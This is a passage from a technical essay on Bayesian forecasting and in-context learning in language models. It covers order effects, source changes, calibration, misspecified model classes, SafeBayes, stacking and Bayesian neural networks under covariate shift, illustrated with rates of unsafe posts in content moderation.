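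Chlon and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen 2.5 models on yes/no sequences. They mixed a 50/50 forecast into each model's own at 1% weight to prevent infinite losses. With 256 examples in a single order, the gap was 0.020 bits (0.014 nats) for the 7B model and 0.011 bits (0.008 nats) for the 14B model.

They consider these gaps small, which is fair for many purposes, but the gaps are large compared with the error of a Bayesian predictor. Given 256 observations from a fixed rate, that predictor has an expected error of only about 1/(2 × 256) = 0.002 nats. Adding the 7B model's gap to this gives roughly the error the predictor would have after 32 observations, and adding the 14B model's gap gives roughly its error after 52. By this estimate, the models don't use most of the information in a long prompt.

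Averaging the forecasts over different orders recovers much of it, as the following gaps show.

| Examples in the prompt | Yes/no, 7B (bits) | Yes/no, 14B (bits) | Four outcomes, 7B (bits) | Four outcomes, 14B (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

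By the same rough calculation, averaging over orders makes 256 yes/no examples worth about 145 for the 7B model and 190 for the 14B model. But each order requires a separate run of the model, and averaging is wrong when order matters, for example when the rate is changing.

The benefit was much smaller on realistic questions. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders reduced log loss by only 0.002 nats, from about 0.724. On school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders lowered expected calibration error only from 0.32 to 0.31, so most of the miscalibration on those problems must have another cause.

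### When the source changes partway through a prompt

Discounting old examples helps when the source changes, but wastes data when the source is steady. In the coin-flip test with a switch from 75% heads to 25%, exact updating that assumes a fixed rate would take about 50 flips after the switch to move the forecast halfway to the new rate. Updating with a discount of 0.88 takes about 5.5. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) applies a similar discount to forecasts of die rolls and normally distributed numbers, with the change at the 51st of 100 observations.

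In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied how old examples interfere with learning from new ones. They trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, but never on both in the same sequence. They then tested the transformers on prompts with up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones. Each quadratic function had two unknown coefficients and no noise, so two examples were generally enough to determine it. With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the transformers' error was almost zero.

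Linear examples at the start of the prompt raised the error on the quadratic function, and more of them usually raised it further. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last, especially after a long run of linear ones. The same happened when the quadratic examples came first. So the number of new examples a model needs after a change depends on how many old ones remain in the prompt.

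Training order also affected recovery. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest when the prompt switched to quadratics, but did much worse when it switched to linear functions. Networks trained on both in random order recovered least from a switch to quadratics.

This kind of interference is avoidable. The networks were never penalised for bad forecasts after a switch because no training sequence contained one. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports that transformers trained on sequences with changes match the best possible baselines. Ordinary pretraining text often changes topic or author, which might be why the language models in the coin-flip study gave less weight to old flips. Rød and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to large language models.

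### Classification tasks and newer models

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) finds that on real classification tasks, accuracy generally rises with the number of labelled examples, while calibration error changes erratically and sometimes increases. A team that adds examples until accuracy stops improving may therefore end up with worse-calibrated probabilities than it had with fewer examples.

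The same paper points out that the examples in a prompt can also serve as a test set. The model assigns probabilities to the possible labels for each example before it reads the actual label, so a user can compare those probabilities with the actual labels. These comparisons are not independent, because each prediction depends on the earlier examples.

In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested how adding a single example to the prompt affects Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on tasks such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The added example shifted the model's general tendency towards that example's label, and the shift was larger when the model had given the label a low probability. The Bayesian mixture described above behaves similarly. Its estimate rises by 0.9 percentage points after an unsafe post, to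 which it assigns a low probability, but falls by only 0.3 after a safe one.

The models were also biased against labels they had seen recently, which is the opposite of what the coin-flip results suggest. Tan and colleagues note that earlier studies had found models favouring recent labels, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model or the task, and a user can't correct for it without measuring it.

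In the language model experiments described so far, the probabilities came directly from the model, without any reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares this with letting models reason before answering. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule in both of its test settings. With reasoning, they gave almost exact answers over ten pieces of evidence when the Bayesian calculation had a simple formula. When there was no simple formula, they recognised this without being told and could handle the problem by writing and running code.

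For a simple base rate, such a model could avoid the waste found in the earlier experiments by counting the labels and applying a formula. With a uniform prior and 35 unsafe posts out of 100, the forecast is 36/102 = 35.3%, regardless of the order of the posts. This is harder when the shift involves the wording of posts, because someone has to specify the candidate explanations and how probable the data are under each one before the model can calculate a forecast.

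## What remains guaranteed when the true distribution is outside the model class

A Bayesian mixture can only reweight the candidate distributions in its class. If none of them is the true distribution, the mixture's total error may grow without limit as observations accumulate. The remaining guarantee compares the mixture with the members of its class instead of with the true distribution.

### The bound for an arbitrary member

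The argument behind the ln(1/w) bound works for any member of the class, not only for the true distribution. If ν is a member with prior weight w, the mixture's probability ξ(x) for a sequence x is at least w ν(x), so

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w) + ln(μ(x)/ν(x)),

where μ is the true distribution. Averaging over the sequences that μ generates gives

total KL divergence of the mixture from the truth ≤ ln(1/w) + total KL divergence of ν from the truth.

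Ryabko (2019) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that the first term does not depend on the distribution that generates the data. The second term can be very small or very large, as the following totals (in nats) show.

| True rate of unsafe posts | Member | Member's total divergence, 1,000 posts | Member's total divergence, a million posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
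| 35% minus 15/t points on post t | 35% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 35% minus 15/√t points on post t | 35% | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 35% | 34% | 0.22 | 222 |
| 35% | 30% | 5.8 | 5,780 |
| 35% | 20% | 61 | 60,900 |

In the first row, the true rate starts at 20% and climbs quickly towards 35%. No fixed rate describes this, but the total divergence of the 35% member never exceeds 0.09 nats. Hutter shows that if a member's total divergence stays below a constant c, the original theorem still holds with the member's prior weight w replaced by w e^(−c). The forecasts therefore still converge to the true probabilities, and if the 35% member has a prior weight of 0.1, the ceiling on total error rises only from 2.30 to 2.39 nats, while the ceiling on the expected number of forecasts off by 0.1 or more rises from 115 to 119.

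When the rate approaches 35% more slowly, as in the second row, the total grows without limit, but slowly enough that the average error per post still goes to zero.

In the last three rows, every post adds the same amount, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of posts. If 30% is the closest member of a finite class of fixed rates, the mixture's actual error also grows at the bound's rate. The remaining guarantee limits regret, the mixture's cumulative log loss minus that of the best member. For any member ν with prior weight w, the mixture's probability ξ(x) is at least w ν(x), so its log loss exceeds that of ν by at most ln(1/w). This holds for every sequence x and requires no assumption about the true distribution.

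The bound applies to all members at once, and the member that gives the lowest ceiling can change over time. Suppose the true rate is 35%, and the class contains 30% with a prior weight of 0.99 and 34% with a prior weight of 0.01. The 30% member gives the lower ceiling for the first 826 posts. After that, the 34% member does, because its smaller gap makes up for its smaller prior weight.

### Classes that come arbitrarily close to the truth

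A model class can exclude the true distribution and still contain members arbitrarily close to it. Ryabko's example is a mixture over all rational rates, each with positive weight. A true rate of 1/√8 (about 35.36%) is irrational, so the mixture excludes it. But the 35% member accumulates only 0.03 nats of divergence over 1,000 posts, and the 35.4% member only 0.4 nats over a million. For any tolerance, some member's error per post is below it, and the extra loss from that member's prior weight becomes negligible when averaged over enough posts. The mixture's average error therefore goes to zero.

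The same reasoning covers some much richer sources. Ryabko proves that a suitable mixture over finite-memory sources, in which the next observation depends only on a limited number of previous ones, can predict every stationary source, that is, every source whose statistics do not change over time. This includes sources with unlimited memory. The average error per observation goes to zero, but the result does not establish how many observations that takes.

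In these cases the prior weights usually affect only how fast the error falls. Ryabko also gives an example in which they determine whether it falls at all. Candidate k predicts k safe posts followed by only unsafe ones, but every post is actually safe. Each candidate eventually gives a safe post zero probability, which makes its log loss infinite, but there are always later candidates that have not yet failed. If the prior weights are proportional to 1/k², the mixture's total log loss over the first 1,000 posts is 7.4 nats, and the probability it gives to an unsafe post falls to about one in a thousand. If each weight is half the previous one, the mixture gives every post after the first a 50% chance of being unsafe, and its total loss over the same 1,000 posts is 692 nats.

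### Concentration on the closest member

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the evidence favours the member of the model class with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior weights concentrate on the set of closest members. If that set has more than one member, the weights within it need not converge. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the weights do converge on a single member. Exponential families, which include the normal, Poisson and Bernoulli distributions, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

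Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend this to much larger classes and add a rate of convergence. Their theorem uses a distance ε that shrinks as the number of observations n grows, though more slowly than 1/√n. Its main conditions are:

- The observations are independent draws from a single distribution.
- The closest member has a finite KL divergence from that distribution.
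- The members that are nearly as close as the closest one, with divergences within ε² of the minimum, have a combined prior weight of at least e^(−Lnε²) for some constant L.
- The class is not too complex. At any distance beyond ε, about e^(nε²) groups are enough to cover the members there, and a statistical test can separate each group from the closest member.

The theorem also assumes limits on how much the probability ratios between members can vary. Under these conditions, the posterior weight of all members farther than a fixed multiple of ε from the closest one goes to zero.

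The first condition excludes rates that change over time and most text, where each word depends on the words before it. The second fails if an outcome occurs that every model in the class gave zero probability, such as a third label when the models allow only two.

Suppose a class contains every rate from 0 to 30% with a uniform prior, and the true rate is 35%. After 1,000 posts, the mixture's forecast is typically about 29.6%, with a posterior standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points. The posterior is therefore concentrated around a rate more than five points too low. A narrow posterior shows that one part of the class fits the data much better than the rest, which can happen whether or not that part contains the true rate.

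Some kinds of misspecification are less harmful. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model with normal errors can still recover the right average relation between inputs and outputs when the real errors have another distribution. That may be enough for someone who only needs a best guess. But if the class fixes the standard deviation of the errors at 1 and the real errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, the model's 95% intervals will contain only about 67% of the outcomes.

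### Candidates of 20% and 50% when the truth is 35%

Suppose the class has two candidates, 20% and 50%, with equal prior weights, and the true rate is 35%. The mixture's first forecast is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%, which is exactly right, but its forecasts get worse with further data.

The KL divergence from the truth is 0.0609 nats per post for the 20% candidate and 0.0457 for the 50% candidate. Each post therefore adds an average of 0.0152 nats to the log odds in favour of the 50% candidate, and after about 302 posts the average log odds correspond to odds of 99 to 1. Individual runs take much longer to settle, because the random variation in the evidence from one post is more than 40 times the average evidence per post. After about 5,100 posts, the 50% candidate has a 95% chance of having the larger weight.

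The mixture eventually forecasts 50% for every post, although the true rate is 35%. Its excess log loss is then about 46 nats per 1,000 posts, compared with 61 for a model that always outputs 20%, but both forecasts are off by 15 percentage points. A small change in the true rate can also change which candidate the mixture settles on. Below 33.9%, the 20% candidate has the lower expected log loss, so at a true rate of 33% the mixture would eventually forecast 20% instead of 50%.

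A mixture of 20% and 50% cannot stay at 35% because it averages probabilities for whole sequences. This amounts to assuming that one of the two rates was chosen before the first post and applies to every post. The data are evidence about which rate was chosen, so the weights have to move towards one of them.

Two settings show the difference:

1. A company runs two kinds of platform, one with a 20% rate of unsafe posts and one with a 50% rate. It picks one at random and deploys the model there permanently.
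2. A single platform has two kinds of user, whose posts are unsafe 20% and 50% of the time. Each post is equally likely to come from either kind, and the model cannot tell which.

In both settings, the first post is unsafe with probability 35%. If it is unsafe, the probability that the second post is also unsafe rises to 41.4% on the randomly chosen platform, because the first post is evidence that the platform has the higher rate. With two kinds of user, the probability stays at 35%. Over many posts, the share of unsafe ones approaches either 20% or 50% on the randomly chosen platform, and 35% with two kinds of user.

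The mixture predicts well for the randomly chosen platform. The true distribution there is an average of the two candidates over whole sequences, rather than either candidate alone. Hutter shows that the error bound still holds for such an average if w is the smallest ratio of a candidate's prior weight to its share in the average. Even with prior weights of 0.9 on the 20% candidate and 0.1 on the 50% candidate, that ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the total error never exceeds ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

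With two kinds of user, no average of the candidates' probabilities for whole sequences is close to the true distribution. The equally weighted average makes a sequence of 1,000 posts with 350 unsafe ones about 10²⁰ times less probable than it really is. The correct forecast averages the candidates' predictions with the same weights at every step, and Bayes' rule does not produce that forecast unless someone adds it to the model class as a candidate.

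### Regret against the best member

The regret bound for a finite class follows directly from the prior weights. For families with adjustable parameters, learning the parameters also adds to the regret. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) shows that learning them usually isn't much harder when no setting is correct.

The lowest achievable worst-case regret depends on whether the data come from a member of the class, are independent draws from any distribution, or are chosen by an adversary who can pick any sequence. One example is the class of normal distributions with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean in an interval of length 10. Over 1,000 observations, the regret is about 4.3 nats if the data come from the class and 4.8 nats for arbitrary sequences. For independent draws from any distribution, the regret approaches the in-class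 value as the number of observations grows.

This result requires a specially built predictor, because neither the standard Bayesian mixture for this family nor the usual optimal predictor for arbitrary sequences achieves it. Feder and Polyanskiy's proof suggests that the predictor needs some protection against distributions that produce extreme values.

More generally, choosing a distribution far from the class is a poor way to make the regret large, because it also increases the loss of the best member. If the true rate is 35% and the class contains only 20% and 50%, the best member's loss over 1,000 posts is 45.7 nats higher than that of the true distribution. A predictor with a uniform prior over all rates has a loss only about 2.8 nats higher, so its regret is about −43 nats. The difficult distributions are therefore those just outside the class, where the best member still predicts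 almost as well as the true distribution.

Feder and Polyanskiy prove a formal version of this for independent observations. They assume that the true distribution belongs to a broader family, and that the regret for learning that family grows more slowly than the number of observations, n. The misspecified regret is then at least the regret for the original class when that class contains the true distribution. Apart from a vanishing term, it is at most the regret for a slightly larger class, which adds every distribution in the broader family that is within a small KL divergence of a member of the original class. That divergence can shrink to zero as n grows.

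Enlarging a class slightly can make it much harder to learn, as this counterexample shows. Each observation is an infinite list of numbers with independent noise. In the class, only the first number has an unknown mean, and the others have mean zero. In the true distribution, the second mean may be anything up to 1/2, the third up to 1/4, and so on. Any enlargement, however small, lets in infinitely many extra means. Means much smaller than 1/√n are undetectable with n observations, so about 5 of the extra means matter after a thousand observations and 10 after a million. The regret therefore grows like (ln n)² instead of ln n.

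Vituri and Feder consider such cases rare. They extend the theorem to batch learning, where a predictor sees a set of observations and is scored only on its next forecast. This is closer to calibrating a model once and then deploying it. In one of their examples, the class contains all rates between 25% and 75%, but the true rate can be anything. After about 1,000 posts, the best achievable worst-case regret on the next forecast is 0.000491 nats, compared with 0.000490 if the true rate is always in the class.

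These predictors can mix over rates outside the class, but Vituri and Feder also study one that can mix only over members of the class, like the Bayesian mixtures described so far. In the yes/no example, this restriction raises the total regret by about 0.3 bits (0.2 nats) compared with the well-specified case, regardless of the number of posts. For smooth families with d parameters and independent data, they prove that the regret on the next forecast is still d/(2n) nats, with a correction of order 1/n². Getting close to the best member therefore takes about as much data as getting close to the truth does in a well-specified class.

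But the best member of the class may be a poor forecaster. If the true rate is 90%, the closest rate in the 25–75% class is 75%, which has an error of 0.072 nats per post. After 1,000 posts, this error is almost 150 times the regret that remains on the next forecast, and more data reduces only the regret.

### Classes too large for a mixture

How well mixtures work on very large classes depends on whether the data come from the class. Ryabko proves that if they do, some mixture over the class is almost as good as any other predictor. Whichever member is the true distribution, the mixture's total error after n observations exceeds the other predictor's by at most 8 ln n nats plus smaller terms. This leading term is about 55 nats for 1,000 observations, so the theorem is more useful for long sequences. He also proves that for some classes, no choice of prior weights can keep the excess below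 a fixed constant for all members and all n, although the excess may grow extremely slowly.

If the true distribution can be anything, a mixture over a class can fail completely even when a simple predictor succeeds. In Ryabko's construction, each member of the class has its own fixed sequence of safe and unsafe labels, of which, for example, 20% are unsafe. The member forecasts a 20% chance of unsafe as long as the data match its sequence, and after the first mismatch it predicts a third label with certainty. Now suppose the data follow one of these sequences. The matching member and a constant forecast of 20% both have a log loss of 0.50 nats per post. But such sequences have about e^(0.50n) typical openings of length n, and a mixture has to divide its prior weight among them. For most sequences, this adds another 0.50 nats per post, so the mixture's loss is 1.00 nats per post, compared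 with 0.69 for always forecasting 50%.

If the model class is countable, a mixture can give each member a positive prior weight w, which keeps its total log-loss regret against that member to at most ln(1/w) on any data. Some familiar uncountable classes have no such guarantee. Ryabko proves that, for the class of stationary sources, no predictor has average regret that vanishes against every member on arbitrary data, although a mixture predicts well when the data come from any stationary source.

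Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the true source, even if some average error then remains unavoidable. The same holds for ordinary finite classes in long deployments. Making the class a thousand times larger adds 6.9 nats to the error bound only once, whereas the error from missing the true rate grows with every post. If the true rate is 35% and the closest rate in the smaller class is 30%, that error exceeds 6.9 nats after about 1,200 posts. For a short deployment, the smaller class may still be better.

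### Low regret does not imply calibration

A predictor can have low regret and still be badly miscalibrated. The mixture of the 20% and 50% candidates has a regret of at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats however long it runs, but once it settles on 50%, only 35% of the posts it scores at 50% are unsafe. A forecaster who always predicts 50% has zero regret against the 50% candidate and the same 15-point calibration error.

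A larger class does not necessarily solve this. Suppose the true rate of unsafe posts alternates between 20% and 50% from one post to the next, and the class contains every fixed rate. A forecaster who notices the alternation but exaggerates it, predicting 10% and 60%, has a log loss about 18 nats lower per 1,000 posts than the best fixed rate, 35%. The regret is therefore well below zero, but the forecasts are miscalibrated, since 20% of the posts scored at 10% are unsafe, as are 50% of those scored at 60%.

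A predictor with low regret and good calibration can still be as uninformative as the base-rate forecaster described earlier. Vituri and Feder give the example of a source that almost always alternates between two outcomes. A mixture over fixed rates soon forecasts about 50% every time, even though the previous outcome almost determines the next.

Regret therefore measures how well a predictor uses its class, and a team needs labelled outcomes to find out whether the class is good enough. This check may not need many labels. If a mixture has settled on 50% and the true rate is 35%, the frequency of unsafe posts among 100 newly labelled posts has a standard error of just under five points, so the 15-point gap is about three standard errors. The mixture can use the same labels only to choose between 20% and 50%.

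## How Bayesian updating can mislead when every candidate is wrong, and the repairs

When every candidate is wrong, a Bayesian mixture can fail to settle on the closest one. It may shift weight back and forth between equally wrong candidates, or give the closest one little weight however much data arrives. In one regression experiment, the mixture had a lower log loss than its best candidate, even though the candidates with the most weight predicted badly.

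### Confidence that changes sides

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidates are a 30% and a 70% chance of heads, with equal prior weights. Each head multiplies the odds of 70% against 30% by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and each tail divides them by the same number, so the log odds are 0.85 nats times the excess of heads over tails. For a fair coin, that excess is a random walk with no preferred direction, and it is typically about √n from zero after n flips. An ordinary result of 55 heads and 45 tails puts the odds at 2.33¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of 70%. The odds after 100 flips are at least that extreme, in either direction, in 37% of runs.

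| Flips | Median odds for the leading candidate | Runs with a forecast at least 18 points off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 to 1 | 34% |
| 100 | 160 to 1 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 120 million to 1 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ to 1 | 98% |

The mixture's first forecast, 50%, is exactly right, but updating on the data then moves it away from that value. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) analyse the same problem with candidates of 20% and 80% in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They point out that someone who took the posterior weights at face value would be strongly convinced that one candidate was better, although both are equally bad.

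The random walk is certain to return to zero, so the trailing candidate eventually takes the lead. Starting from odds of 4,800 to 1, half of all runs return to even odds within about 220 flips. Under the mixture's own distribution, the probability of ever returning to even odds is only about 1 in 2,400.

This makes the mixture badly calibrated. It forecasts about 70% while it favours the 70% candidate and about 30% while it favours the other, but heads come up half the time in both cases. These errors may not cancel even over a long run, because random walks tend to spend long periods on one side of zero. In about 41% of long runs, the mixture favours the same candidate more than 90% of the time, which puts its average forecast above 66% or below 34%.

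The moderation mixture of 20% and 50% would behave like this at a true rate of 33.9%, where both candidates fit the data equally well on average. Even at 35%, where the posterior eventually concentrates on the 50% candidate, the 20% candidate has the higher posterior probability after 302 posts in about a third of runs.

### A posterior that never reaches the best classifier

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a case in which one classifier is clearly the best but the posterior never settles on it. The candidates are an infinite list of classifiers, each of which predicts a yes/no label from its own feature of the input. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so they make the common assumption that each classifier has an unknown error rate that is the same for every input.

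Suppose the best classifier is wrong on 20% of examples and all the others are wrong on 30%. The worse classifiers are all correct on the 40% of examples that are easy, and on the 60% that are hard, each is right with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the probability that any particular worse classifier has made no errors is about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the list of classifiers is infinite, and usually at least one of the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so has made no errors.

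Grünwald and Langford use a prior whose weights fall only slightly faster than 1 divided by the position in the list. The lucky classifier's position therefore gives it a penalty of about 600 × ln 2 = 416 nats. The best classifier has made about 200 mistakes, which add about 500 nats to its log loss. So Bayes' rule favours the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 30% of new examples. With more data, the lucky classifier makes mistakes too, but by then another classifier further down the list has made none.

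The argument works whenever the inferior classifiers' error rate is less than half the entropy, in bits, of the best classifier's errors. For example, if the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the others can be wrong up to 36% of the time. Grünwald and Langford prove that averaging over the whole posterior, instead of picking the most probable classifier, gives an error rate at least about as high.

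The regret bound still holds here, but it limits log loss, not the number of wrong labels. When the mixture predicts the wrong label, it has given the correct one a probability of at most 50%, so its log loss on that example is at least ln 2 nats. The bound therefore allows the mixture to be wrong on up to 72% of examples when the best classifier is wrong on 20%, which is worse than random guessing.

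The assumption of a constant error rate makes the class misspecified. The inferior classifiers all agree on easy examples, so a predictor that compared their features could recognise those examples and label them perfectly, but no single member does this. Grünwald and Langford also show that a simpler method does find the best classifier. It calculates an upper limit on each classifier's true error rate from its mistakes so far and its prior weight, then picks the classifier with the lowest limit.

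### Good log loss from bad members

In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) call that example quite artificial but note that a similar failure occurs in ordinary linear regression. In the published version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) generated observations with 50 random inputs and an output equal to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. They set all the inputs and the output to exactly zero for about half of the observations, chosen by a coin flip.

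The candidates were linear models that used the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50. They all assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, which was their only mistake. The closest candidate used the right four inputs with the right coefficients.

Until about 100 observations, the mixture's expected squared error was about three times that of the closest member, even though the zeros lie exactly on the correct regression line. The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, and the mixture was overconfident, with larger squared errors than its own distribution implied. In a comparison experiment without the zeros, where the constant-noise assumption was correct, the same method performed very well.

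The mixture eventually recovered, but much more slowly with 100 inputs to choose from. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number, though finite experiments cannot prove this. They also found that several standard model selection methods, including cross-validation, had severe problems on the same data. The effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points varied slightly instead of being exactly zero. Grünwald and Roos cite a study by De Heide that found the problem in some real datasets.

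During the same first 100 observations, the mixture's total log loss was lower than that of the closest member. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. The predictions of models with many inputs differ for most observations but are nearly the same when all the inputs are zero, so the average of their predictive distributions is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This average fits the data better than any single member can, since each member has the same noise level at every input. A low log loss implies a low squared error for a single member, but an average of members can have a low log loss even if its regression line is far off.

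A lead of this kind is strong evidence against the model. If a particular member generated the data, the mixture's probability for the data divided by that member's would average at most 1, so by Markov's inequality this ratio would exceed eᴷ with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. After about 90 observations the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead. If the model and prior are right, the probability of a lead that large is below one in ten trillion.

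Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayesian updating is fine for users who care only about log loss. It causes problems for users who want a best guess, an estimate of its error, or an explanation of which inputs matter.

### Bayesian neural networks on shifted inputs

A Bayesian average can fail after a shift for reasons other than a wrong model class. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings of its parameters, weighted by their posterior probability, while standard training finds a single setting, roughly the most probable one. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) try to explain a surprising result from comparing the two on small photographs. The Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate on photographs like those in training, but on heavily pixelated versions it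 was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

Their simplest example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a parameter, so the training images contain no evidence about the parameters for those corners. The posterior for those parameters is the same as the prior, however many images the network sees. If noise in deployment brightens the corners, the network multiplies them by effectively random numbers and passes the results on.

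Standard training avoids this because the prior is highest at zero, so without evidence to the contrary, zero is the most probable value for each corner parameter and the single network ignores the corners. The random values would cancel in the average prediction of a linear model, but neural networks are not linear, so the errors remain.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear equation, such as two pixels that are always equal. Noise tends to break such patterns, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them, which agrees with their results. On MNIST images with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an average of ten separately trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions of one architecture trained on MNIST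 were almost 20 points less accurate than the single network.

The class in these experiments does contain a good member, the single network, but the training data cannot distinguish it from members that would fail in deployment. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps parameters close to zero in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with the average of ten networks in most tests, but they still did worse than the single network on images with altered contrast. The experiments covered only small networks because the accurate sampling method they used is so slow.

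### Learning more slowly

When every candidate is wrong, one repair is to make each observation change the candidates' weights less. The ordinary rule multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the observation. The modified rule first raises that probability to a power η, called the learning rate, which is usually below 1. At η = 1 the two rules are the same, and at η = 0 the weights never change. The learning rate weakens old and new observations equally, unlike the discount on old coin flips in the language model experiments.

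For the fair coin, a learning rate of 0.1 divides the log odds by ten. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 2.33 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1, and the forecast is 58% instead of 70%. But the log odds still follow a spreading random walk, and after 10,000 flips the odds are typically as extreme as ordinary updating makes them after 100. The lower rate also slows learning when one of the candidates is right. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the average log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 after about 14 flips with ordinary updating and 136 with a learning rate of 0.1.

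The method works better when one member is closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen show that for a small enough η, the modified rule is equivalent to ordinary updating on a different class, in which the true distribution takes the place of the closest member. Standard convergence results then apply. In the new class, each member's probability for an outcome is the true probability times (member's probability / closest member's probability)^η, and these must add up to at most 1. For the moderation class of 20% and 50% with a true rate of 35%, where 50% is the closest member, the condition is

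0.35 × (0.2/0.5)^η + 0.65 × (0.8/0.5)^η ≤ 1,

which holds for η up to about 0.07. At that rate the average log odds take about 4,300 posts to reach 99 to 1, instead of 302. The slower pace prevents the mixture from becoming nearly certain of the 20% candidate after an unlucky start. However, it still ends up forecasting 50% when the true rate is 35%.

Nobody knows the right η in advance, since it depends on the true distribution. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm estimates it from the data:

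1. Choose a set of learning rates. The main regression experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the observations in order, updating the weights after each one.
3. Before each update, calculate every candidate's log loss on the new observation and average these losses using the current weights.
4. Pick the learning rate with the lowest total.

The third step averages the candidates' losses, whereas the mixture's own log loss is computed after averaging their forecasts. If a mixture gives equal weight to forecasts of 30% and 70% for a fair coin, its own forecast of 50% has a log loss of 0.69 nats, but the average of the two candidates' losses is 0.78. Scoring the candidates separately removes the benefit of averaging forecasts, so hypercompression cannot improve a learning rate's score. Choosing η by the mixture's own log loss tends to give values close to 1 and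 did not fix the problem.

In the regression experiment, SafeBayes quickly found the right four inputs and had a much lower squared error than ordinary updating. It needed about twice as many observations as in the comparison experiment, as expected when half of the observations are zeros. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary updating.

SafeBayes would not help with the fair coin, because both candidates have the same expected log loss and so every learning rate has the same expected score. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material to their 2017 paper that generalized updating cannot handle every problem caused by misspecification.

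### Choosing weights by the score of the blend

Stacking blends the candidates' forecasts using the fixed weights that would have given the lowest total log loss on the data. These weights are not treated as probabilities that each candidate is true. If the candidates have adjustable parameters, each has to predict observations that were not used to fit it, or the most flexible candidate will look better than it is.

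With candidates of 30% and 70% and a result of 55 heads in 100 flips, the best weight on the 70% candidate is (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.625. The blended forecast is then 55%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 70%. As flips accumulate, the blend approaches the correct 50%. For the moderation class, with candidates of 20% and 50%, the blend approaches 35%.

Stacking therefore solves the problem that a lower learning rate does not, but it has to estimate the weights. Each free weight adds to the error like any other fitted parameter, so blending 1,001 candidates could add 0.05 nats per forecast after 10,000 observations. If one of those candidates is correct, ordinary updating with equal prior weights adds an average of at most 0.0007 nats per observation over the same period. A blend also cannot forecast a rate outside the range of its candidates. If the true rate rose to 60%, a blend of 20%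 and 50% could forecast at most 50%.

### Enlarging the class

A user can also add the missing distributions and leave Bayes' rule unchanged. Suppose the user adds a 50% candidate to the coin's class with a prior weight of 1%. Its average log odds against the other two candidates combined correspond to even odds after about 80 flips and to 99 to 1 after about 145. By the usual bound, the total error never exceeds ln 100 = 4.6 nats, whereas the original mixture accumulates about 77 nats of error in the first 1,000 flips.

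If the user does not know which rate is missing, the class can include every rate from 30% to 70%. The class is then convex, meaning that any average of its members is also a member. Grünwald and van Ommen show that convexity is what matters in general. In a convex class, the mixture's forecast for the next observation is itself a member, so the mixture cannot get a low log loss by combining bad members into a forecast unlike any of them.

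A continuous range of parameters does not necessarily make a model class convex. Regression coefficients can take any value, but the average of two bell curves with different centres may have two peaks, so the average of two regression models is generally not a regression model of the same kind. Making the class convex would require allowing noise with any number of peaks, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. In their experiment, a smaller addition might be enough, such as a model with less noise when all the inputs are zero. Ordinary updating did very well when they trained it only on observations whose inputs were not all zero.

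### The case for checking the model

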